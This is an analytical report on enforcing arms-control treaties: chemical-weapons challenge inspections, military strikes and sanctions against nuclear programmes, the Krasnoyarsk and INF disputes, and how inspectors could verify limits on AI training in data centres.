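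Managed access is the set of rules that lets the inspected state protect its secrets while inspectors check for a breach. Under Part X, the state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random and, in exceptional cases, can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. Chlorine, the chemical Syria used most often, is not on those lists because it has so many ordinary uses, so a test limited in this way could miss it.

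In return, the state must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. It may not use managed access to hide a breach. If it closes a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the room is unrelated to the accusation. It might, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

The inspectors and the state negotiate over whether a covered machine is a trade secret or evidence, because no judge is present to decide. If they cannot agree, the inspectors can only record how much access they had. Members have no legal right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the inspectors cannot force their way in.

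After the final report, the Council considers whether a breach has occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the inspection's cost. Trapp, who advised negotiators on the convention and later worked for the OPCW, notes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that the treaty is vague about who finally decides on non-compliance. He infers from the voting rules that the Council can decide. Substantive decisions need two thirds of the Council's members, or 28 votes, so 14 members could prevent a finding by withholding their support. An accuser therefore needs many more allies to get the Council to act on the inspectors' findings than the very few it needs to get an inspection.

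### Nearly three decades without a request

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. No member had requested an investigation of alleged use either, which is a separate procedure for examining the scene of a suspected attack. By October 2017 the OPCW had carried out about 6,600 routine inspections of declared sites.

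No request for a challenge inspection became public in 2026 either, though members accused Russia of violations. In February, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in poisonous frogs. Russia called the accusation absurd, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). In March, the European Union (2026) accused Russia of systematically using riot-control agents as weapons in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. FDD (2026), an American research organisation, called for an OPCW investigation inside Russia. It said members had so far relied on diplomatic statements, formal questions and keeping Russia out of a leadership post on the Council.

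A challenge inspection would be useful inside Russia, where outsiders have no other way into a laboratory or chemical store. It would add little in Ukraine, which can invite the OPCW to the attack sites and has done so.

### The 2018 strikes on Syria

On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, near Damascus, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to chemical weapons, aiming 76 at Barzah, a research centre that OPCW inspectors were already visiting. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council had ordered two visits a year. A year after that order, inspectors had found no listed chemicals in their samples from the centre and no activity that broke the convention.

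Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection. They had precise coordinates and said they were confident in their evidence, so they could have met every requirement for a request. He also doubts that the earlier visits proved much. Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January 2017, postponed it on security grounds, and did not admit inspectors until 25 February. Even then, the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have cut Syria's warning from more than five weeks to about five days, if Syria had followed the rules.

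The United States, Britain and France could have requested a challenge inspection of Barzah, but it would not have served the same purpose as the strikes. The Pentagon described the strikes as a response to Syria's continued use of chemical weapons. The three governments had already concluded for themselves that Syria had violated the treaty and moved on to the penalty. An inspection could not have established who attacked Douma, but it could have shown whether Barzah was a weapons site. Bombing the site first made that harder to determine. American officials also admitted that Syria had most likely kept some ability to carry out chemical attacks.

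### Why governments have not asked

The most convincing reason is that states fear finding nothing. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that if the OPCW searched in Syria and found nothing, Russia would have "ammunition" to discredit the organisation. She was discussing investigations of alleged attacks, but a state that demanded a challenge inspection would be even more exposed, because the Council must then consider whether that state had abused its right to request one.

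Syria had a great deal to hide. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 it had declared may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. But a government that rightly suspected Syria could still have chosen the wrong building to inspect. Barzah may have been one, since two OPCW visits had found nothing there.

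American accusations against Iran raise the same difficulty. In November 2018 Kenneth Ward, the American ambassador to the OPCW, said that Iran had failed to declare a chemical weapons production facility and munitions it had sent to Libya in the 1980s. He also said that Iran was pursuing, for offensive use, chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Iran denied the charges, and the United States did not request an inspection. Inspectors could hardly have settled a dispute about shipments made thirty years earlier. Research on drugs that act on the nervous system can have a legitimate medical purpose, so even a successful visit might have left both sides claiming to be right. After the failure to find stockpiles in Iraq, another inconclusive search would have been especially damaging for Washington. This explanation is inferred from the charges, not from any record of American deliberations.

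A second worry is that a request could expose intelligence sources, because the accused state receives it and can try to work out who supplied the information. This is a plausible explanation for Iran, where an accuser might have had to identify a secret laboratory. It explains less about Syria, since the missile strikes revealed which sites the three governments suspected, although they did not have to give Syria their evidence.

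Governments may also fear retaliation in kind. After Navalny survived an earlier poisoning in August 2020 and was treated in Germany, Russia used Article IX to demand Germany's test results and biological samples within ten days, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. Russia demanded information rather than an inspection, but the case shows how quickly a state under suspicion can use the procedure against its accuser. Countries with large chemical industries and military laboratories would have the most to lose from an exchange of inspections. The evidence is thin, though, and Russia could demand an inspection of a German site even if Germany never requested one in Russia.

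Governments can try softer procedures before requesting a challenge inspection, but they are not required to. Under Article IX, a member can put questions to another directly or through the Executive Council, and the other must answer within ten days. If the member that asked is not satisfied, it can ask the Council for more information, which may involve a group of experts. It can also ask for a special session of the Council and, if its doubts remain after 60 days, of all members.

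The five European governments used the Council procedure on 5 March 2026, and Russia replied eight days later. France wrote to the Council about the matter again on 4 May, 60 days after the request, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). Being able to ask questions first can explain why a government does not start with an inspection, but not why nobody requests one after the questions have failed.

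Protection by a major power explains more of that reluctance, although it has no effect on the vote to stop an inspection. If Syria had turned inspectors away, or if they had found nerve agent, the obvious next step would have been the Security Council, where Russia could protect both Syria and itself. An accuser would therefore risk an embarrassing failure for a success that might change little. This explanation fits Syria and Russia well but Iran less well, because Russia and China had voted for the nuclear sanctions on Iran.

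### What members used in Syria

The OPCW set up its Fact-Finding Mission for Syria in 2014. The mission took over much of the work of the treaty's formal investigations, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible. It also had trouble reaching the evidence. After the Douma attack, explosives and a hostile crowd helped keep its team out of the town for almost a week after it arrived in Syria.

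Members added the attribution team in 2018. In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, an opinion article by a Syrian human-rights advocate). Syria was supposed to have given up all its sarin before those attacks. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concluded that Syria had either hidden some in 2013 or made more.

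In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks and everything else it still held, and to correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in OPCW bodies. Syria remained a member with all its obligations and could still attend meetings. The suspension came more than four years after the attacks and was a light penalty for a government that had used sarin on its own people.

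The suspension did not change the behaviour of Assad's government. Progress came after his fall in December 2024, when the new authorities opened sites and records to inspectors. Members had required Syria to complete every step demanded in 2020 before it could regain its rights. In November 2025 they allowed the Council to restore those rights based on progress instead. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues that OPCW officials had raised about Syria's declaration were still open at the end of June. The Council had good reason to reward a government that was cooperating, but a future violator could conclude that members will relax their conditions once relations improve.

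Destruction has begun but is now short of money. Syria and the OPCW had destroyed 42 munitions in August 2026, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, partly because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) put the shortfall at a quarter of the €83 million annual budget.

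### Missed destruction deadlines

Members have been much more lenient about late destruction of declared weapons. Russia and the United States both missed the convention's final deadline of April 2012. Members had agreed in December 2011, over Iran's objection, to let them continue under closer reporting rather than treat them as violators. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

Japan is responsible for destroying chemical weapons that its army left in China during the Second World War. China says that Japan has missed four deadlines and could miss a fifth in 2027, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. China held a side event at the members' annual conference in November 2026 to press its complaint.

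These cases support the managerial school. The weapons were declared, inspectors could watch the work, and the delays came largely from cost and technical difficulty. Members would have learned nothing new from a challenge inspection, and a heavy penalty would not have sped up the construction of a destruction plant. According to Trapp, the OPCW's mix of informal questions, technical help and new targets worked well until the chemical attacks in Syria. Assad's government was hiding and using weapons, and patience gave it more time to do so.

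### Whether an unused power still deters

Defenders of challenge inspections can argue that they may deter violations without ever being used. A state considering a secret plant has to allow for inspectors arriving within days, and may decide that the plant is not worth the risk. Greengarden replies that challenge inspections will deter states only if members show they are willing to use them. Members did not use the procedure during the Syrian war or after the Navalny poisonings, so a government that watched this has little reason to expect an inspection now.

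Syria is the clearest evidence against the claim that challenge inspections deter cheating. Its government kept undeclared chemical weapons for more than a decade while any other member of the convention could have demanded an inspection. This does not rule out a weaker effect, since Assad might have kept even more weapons, or stored them in fewer places, if challenge inspections had not existed. Syria also provides no evidence about governments that considered cheating and decided against it.

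The OPCW has maintained the skills needed for a challenge inspection. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised in Slovakia with real chemical agents. But by the end of that month, according to the OPCW, 51 members had not named an entry point for inspectors and 107 had not supplied information about which radio frequencies a team could use. About a quarter of members did not offer inspectors the two-year visas that the treaty requires. A suspected state could use any of these gaps to delay a team without openly refusing it. Most inspectors must also leave the OPCW after seven years, although it has been able to rehire some of them since 2024.

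The records that inspectors have obtained in Syria since 2025 could help settle the argument. If Syrian officials moved stocks, split up production or rehearsed for a visit at 12 hours' notice, then the threat of a challenge inspection affected their behaviour even though nobody carried it out. If they planned around routine inspections and air strikes but ignored challenge inspections, the threat had probably lost its force there. Similar records from a state that gave up a secret programme would be more useful, because they could show whether it feared discovery or simply no longer wanted the weapons. The first real request for a challenge inspection would also test the deterrent. If other states then corrected their declarations, disuse had probably weakened it and the request had restored some of its force.

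## Force, national sanctions and threats to withdraw

When treaty bodies stalled, governments acted outside them. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and American and European sanctions cut off much of Iran's income from oil. The United States and the Soviet Union could not safely do either to each other, so each relied on the threat to withdraw from agreements that both wanted. An AI treaty between the United States and China would depend heavily on the same threat.

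### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started up. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that a nuclear-armed Iraq would threaten its survival. All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter but imposed no penalty on Israel.

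Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the reactor would probably not have given Iraq a bomb. He is replying to defenders of the raid, who point out that Iraq still had none when it went to war over Kuwait. Iraq expected the reactor to make about 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, while France estimated 4 and Israel 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5. Making enough for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. French technicians worked there every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

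After the raid, Saddam Hussein freed an imprisoned physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. That work included building the calutrons that inspectors pursued around Iraq in 1991.

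The best counter-argument is that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved harder. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, agrees that the new route was slower. But she finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, and that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability a decade later. Reiter dates the weapons effort earlier, to an order Saddam gave in 1979. Much of the evidence comes from Iraqi scientists who dispute one another's accounts, so it is uncertain exactly how much the programme grew. Both authors still find that Iraq tried harder after the raid, and the programme continued until the 1991 war stopped it.

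### Syria, 2007

The Israeli strike on the reactor at Dair Alzour is a better example of force working. It destroyed the building, and no evidence has emerged that Syria tried to replace it. Israel did not acknowledge the strike until 2018 and so gave no legal justification at the time. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, which weakened any complaint it could make, and the Security Council did not condemn the attack.

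Braut-Hegghammer offers a possible explanation in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A state at an early stage may find that rebuilding costs too much or that nobody will sell it the technology again. A state that can already produce bomb material keeps its expertise after an attack and has a new reason to build a deterrent. Syria fits this hypothesis but cannot confirm it, because civil war began there less than four years after the attack.

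### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran had mastered uranium enrichment long before Israel and the United States bombed its plants in June 2025. Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel said it was defending itself against an imminent nuclear threat, and the United States told the Security Council it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. The Arms Control Association calls the strikes illegal. The UN Charter permits force without the Council's approval only in self-defence against an armed attack. Many lawyers extend this right to an imminent attack, but few extend it to a weapon that a state might build later.

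The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva with the IAEA's Rafael Grossi present. Iran calls both campaigns aggression, and the Security Council authorised neither.

The June 2025 attacks affected an unfinished reactor and seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026). According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the attacks are believed to have destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. In the 2026 war, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

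After the 2025 strikes, Iranian officials said the country had stopped enriching uranium. The attacks therefore probably bought time, but they left behind uranium that Iran had already enriched. The IAEA's last estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. Grossi has said this stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the stock likely survived. Iran had probably moved it into tunnels at Isfahan that were too deep for American bombs to destroy. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the tunnel entrance in satellite images but could not go in to check.

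Iran also seems to be continuing to build underground. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, found more road activity in 2026 than ever before at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, according to The Times of Israel. It could not tell whether Iran had moved centrifuges there. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in November that the country had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The strikes gave Iran good reason to continue this practice, though it had built the Fordow plant inside a mountain long before 2025.

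### Inspections after the strikes

As in Iraq after the bombing of 1998, the use of force in Iran deprived the outside world of inspections, its best source of information. The IAEA stopped its checks when the June 2025 attacks began, and by the end of that month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but the second war interrupted their work again. Between the start of that war and November 2026 they visited only Bushehr, in June and September. The IAEA still could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

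Iran blames the attackers. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the Board that the IAEA had itself suspended verification by withdrawing its staff. He cited Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers events that make a treaty impossible to perform, and Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. In November he added that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded details of its materials and sites, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. He also contrasted the Board's failure to condemn the strikes with the many resolutions that followed the Osirak raid.

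The states that referred Iran to the Security Council accept that safety concerns have affected inspections. But in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they say that the IAEA sees no current technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors away from the damaged sites, and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

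Iran's complaint about the attacks is stronger than its claim of impossibility. Courts rarely accept either of Najafi's legal arguments, and the International Court of Justice rejected both in 1997, when Hungary used them to justify abandoning a dam project on the Danube. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped the June 2025 attacks. Danger to inspectors also cannot explain why Iran has not sent the written reports it owes on its uranium. More likely, Iran fears that the reports would help an enemy choose its next targets. That fear is reasonable, but if so, Iran is choosing not to report. Inspection depends on states believing that what they declare will not be used to attack them, and the strikes have damaged that belief well beyond Iran.

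### Sanctions by individual governments

National sanctions don't need a Security Council vote. From 2012 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled payments for Iranian oil, but exempted banks whose governments reduced purchases. The EU stopped buying the oil and banned its insurers from covering shipments. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and its currency lost more than half its value. In November 2013 Iran accepted an interim nuclear deal, which led to the full agreement of 2015.

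Researchers disagree about how much of this the sanctions achieved. Richard Nephew, who helped to run the American sanctions, argues in *The Art of Sanctions* (2018) that pressure must be painful but also come with a clear way to end it. Trita Parsi, in *Losing an Enemy* (2017), gives more credit to an American concession. In secret talks in Oman, American officials had signalled that they could accept some enrichment in Iran. Parsi's view has some support, because Iran kept installing centrifuges while the sanctions were hurting it most.

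The years after 2018 allow a rough comparison with 2013. The United States left the deal and cut Iran's oil exports even further, but it now demanded that Iran end all enrichment and make large changes to its foreign policy. Iran enriched more uranium and signed no new deal. The terms were not the only difference, since Europe opposed the new sanctions and the United States had just broken its commitments under the old deal. Still, the two periods suggest that sanctions helped in 2013 because Iran could get relief on terms it could accept.

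Sanctions in general have a modest record. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues counted about a third of 204 sanctions episodes as at least partly successful. Robert Pape had earlier re-examined the 40 successes in a previous edition and accepted only five. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that such counts miss the main effect, which is deterrence. States that depend on American trade or protection tend to avoid weapons programmes because they expect sanctions, so the states that end up under sanctions are mostly those with less to lose.

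If Miller is right, the United States could use sanctions to keep many smaller countries inside an AI treaty. Sanctions would work less well against China, which can retaliate by restricting exports that American industry needs, as it did with rare-earth metals in 2025.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Two equal powers can enforce a treaty by reciprocity, with each keeping its promises only as long as the other does. Arms-control treaties usually let a party withdraw at a few months' notice if its supreme interests are at stake. International law also lets a party suspend a bilateral treaty after a serious breach by the other side. The threat to respond in kind also sustains the tariff cuts in the model of Downs and his co-authors.

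The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 to limit defences against nuclear missiles. Large early-warning radars could help guide such defences, so the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space.

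The ABM Treaty's joint commission could not settle the dispute over the Soviet radar. The Reagan administration declared the radar a violation, and by 1988 it was considering whether to call it a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to suspend the treaty. It also said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. The Soviet Union stopped construction in 1987 and offered to dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to follow the Soviet interpretation of the ABM Treaty. In September 1989 it dropped that condition. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar had violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union then dismantled it.

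American pressure probably contributed to this result, because Moscow had linked the radar to the ABM Treaty before giving way. The Soviet Union wanted to keep that treaty, which stood in the way of Reagan's plans for missile defences in space, far more than it wanted an unfinished radar. But Mikhail Gorbachev was also cutting military spending and seeking better relations with the West, and a less reform-minded leader might have held out. Even under these favourable conditions, the Soviet Union took six years after the radar's discovery to decide to dismantle it.

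### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each could inspect the other's sites for ten years after that. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty, and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

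The United States raised Russia's 9M729 missile in the INF Treaty's commission, imposed sanctions on two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own, but Russia still deployed the 9M729. President Trump said in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and his administration gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance only afterwards, in December. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States tested a cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

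The threat failed partly because Russia no longer valued the treaty as much as the Soviet Union had valued the ABM Treaty. Its leaders had complained for years that China and other neighbours could build missiles that Russia could not. American officials had the same complaint about China. Russia also had little reason to think that giving up its missile would save the treaty, because Trump had announced the withdrawal before his administration set the deadline. The United States had already left the ABM Treaty in 2002 for reasons of its own, to build missile defences.

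### When both main parties hold a veto

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI treaty, both have Security Council vetoes and nuclear weapons. Other states would therefore take a far greater risk in using the force clauses in draft treaties against them than against weaker countries. The main penalty either of the two could impose on the other would be to stop complying itself.

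This penalty would be harder to use than it was in the missile treaties, because it would restart the race that the treaty was meant to stop. If a government seemed willing to restart the race, its rival might suspect that it wanted an excuse to leave, as Russia could suspect in 2018. Krasnoyarsk suggests an alternative. The United States withheld another agreement that Moscow wanted, and got the radar dismantled without building banned defences itself. Washington and Beijing would have a similar option if they tied AI limits to benefits that either could suspend while still obeying the limits.

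## Short-notice inspection of AI data centres

American satellites could see the Krasnoyarsk radar, so Washington and Moscow argued about its purpose rather than its existence. Outsiders would see much less of a hidden training run, and a government that suspected one would want inspectors inside the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds short-notice inspections in six.

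No government is known to have accepted short-notice inspections of AI data centres. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services for the Chinese public, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, but this gives foreign governments no access. The most detailed inspection clause is in the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, a variant of MIRI's proposal.

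### What would raise suspicion

If a party to the treaty put 10,000 H100-equivalents in an undeclared warehouse, the chips would fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they would draw roughly 10 megawatts continuously and need cooling towers or very large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small warehouse would stand out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

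A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt detection limit is based on one public test, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the test did not involve deliberate concealment, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

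Electricity records would support the suspicion but not prove it, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw power steadily. Chip sales could reveal more. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has located only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as the warehouse holds.

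An informant could connect these clues to an address. The MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations and offer asylum to informants and their families. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes whistleblower programmes as ready to use but dependent on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

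### What inspectors would examine

Under the MIRI draft, the host country must open the site within 24 hours of a request for inspection, far sooner than the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The operator could still erase its records, but it would struggle to remove 1,250 eight-chip servers unnoticed.

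Inspectors would begin by counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records and with a register that each party must update every 90 days. They would also look at the cables and switches. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so fast links between the servers would suggest that the chips could work on a single run.

The 10,000 unregistered chips in the warehouse would violate the draft whatever they were computing, because it forbids any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites. Inspectors would only have to establish that the chips are there, much as a chemical test only has to detect a banned substance.

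### Lawful and unlawful work on the same chips

Most chips would be in declared sites, where inspectors would have to find out how the chips had been used. A sample that contains sarin is strong evidence of a violation because sarin has no civilian use. But a data centre can help design medicines one week and train a banned model the next, and the chips will look the same afterwards. Chlorine, which has many civilian uses, caused a similar difficulty in Syria, though inspectors there could at least look for victims and cylinders.

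Inspectors could adapt the material balance that UNSCOM used in Iraq. They would estimate the most computation the site could have performed and subtract the work the operator had declared. For example, 10,000 H100s running at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. A run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 4 percent of that capacity. Idle chips and equipment faults could easily explain a gap of that size, so inspectors would need very accurate records to distinguish them from an undeclared run.

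Inspectors could also test whether declared work was genuine by re-running part of it. The operator would provide the code, the data and two copies of the model saved at different points in training. Inspectors would start from the earlier copy and check that the same steps produced the later one. A match would be good evidence that the declared run took place, but it would not rule out other runs. An operator might also design code and data to fool the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem.

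Inspectors could use sensors to identify what a chip is doing during their visit. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on previously unseen models. It identified training mainly by the step that updates the model's parameters, which inference does not have.

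An operator could falsify the readings a chip reports through its own software, but the operator does not control an inspector's probe. Someone has to attach the probe, though, and it cannot show what the chip did before then. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar measurements to check whether a chip's work matches its operator's declaration.

Inspectors visiting a declared site could confirm how many chips it had, what they were running and some of what they had run before. They would be much less able to rule out a training run that had already finished. If the operator had deleted its logs, inspectors could report only that some computing time was unaccounted for, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's missing growth media. A treaty could reduce this problem by making it a violation to lose or withhold the records.

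### Why states might refuse to open their sites

Even a reliable inspection could be unacceptable to the country that has to admit it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that access which proves compliance usually reveals other secrets too. In their model, one state monitors another that has promised not to arm. In a simplified form that ignores the lower value of future gains, the second state keeps its promise if

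[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where τ is the chance that monitoring detects a secret effort, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in a given period, G is the gain from success compared with being punished, k is the cost of the effort, and S is the reward for compliance that the cheat would lose. The λ on the left is there because the model assumes that everyone notices a successful effort at once.

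To deter cheating when S is 10, G is 30, k is 1 and λ is 0.2, monitoring must detect at least 37.5 percent of secret efforts. If λ rises to 0.3, the minimum rises to about 71 percent. A state that could succeed faster by cheating must therefore grant more access to make its promise credible.

Access also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much about the other's weaknesses that it gains more by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. If preventing cheating requires more access than this, no agreement can work. Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them against Saddam Hussein's government. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could monitor by espionage. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces, because those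 limits would have required inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman also show that the temptation to cheat cannot prevent an agreement if monitoring reveals nothing except compliance. This is a strong reason to develop inspection methods that protect secrets. But in their model, arming is a cost that both sides would prefer to avoid. Training large AI models also earns money and has civilian uses, so governments would give up more by stopping than their model assumes.

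In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI. Large data centres are easy to count, like missile silos, but the work inside them is mixed with ordinary industry, as in biotechnology. Inspectors checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its security agencies. They might also have a chance to steal a model, because a finished AI model, unlike a chemical factory, can fit on a portable drive.

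### How much an operator could hide

Some of the managed-access rules for chemical sites, such as random selection, would work in a data centre with little change. Serial numbers reveal little about what the chips compute, but logs and re-runs are harder to protect because they contain the secret information. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides would guard. These could repeat part of a training run and report only whether the results matched.

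Cryptographic proofs might eventually do the same job without a shared cluster, by letting an operator prove that a run had followed the rules without showing anyone the code or data. Inspectors could also watch what enters and leaves a site. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording digital fingerprints of the data that crosses a data centre's link to the outside world. The method would not help find undeclared sites.

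Even limited data can reveal more than a state intended. Daley warns that a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially when analysts combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

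Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state restricts access for fear of spying, the restrictions create doubt, and other states respond by demanding more access. Even a small difference over inspections can matter. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. They failed to agree, though other issues also divided them, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance.

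### The tools available in 2026

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 technical mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least mature. Inspectors could already use cloud companies' billing records, which show who rented how many chips and for how long. But each company sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover chips that a laboratory owns. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's activity with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates.

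Inspectors could also use methods from checks on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, but calls audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies give their customers "novel". Video can help show that chips are where they should be, but it can't show what they are computing.

Other tools are still experimental. The H200 study used a single chip, whereas a treaty would need results from whole data centres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whole data centres, but uses simulated data because real recordings were lacking. Meters built into chips could count operations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade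 checks based on chips or external sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

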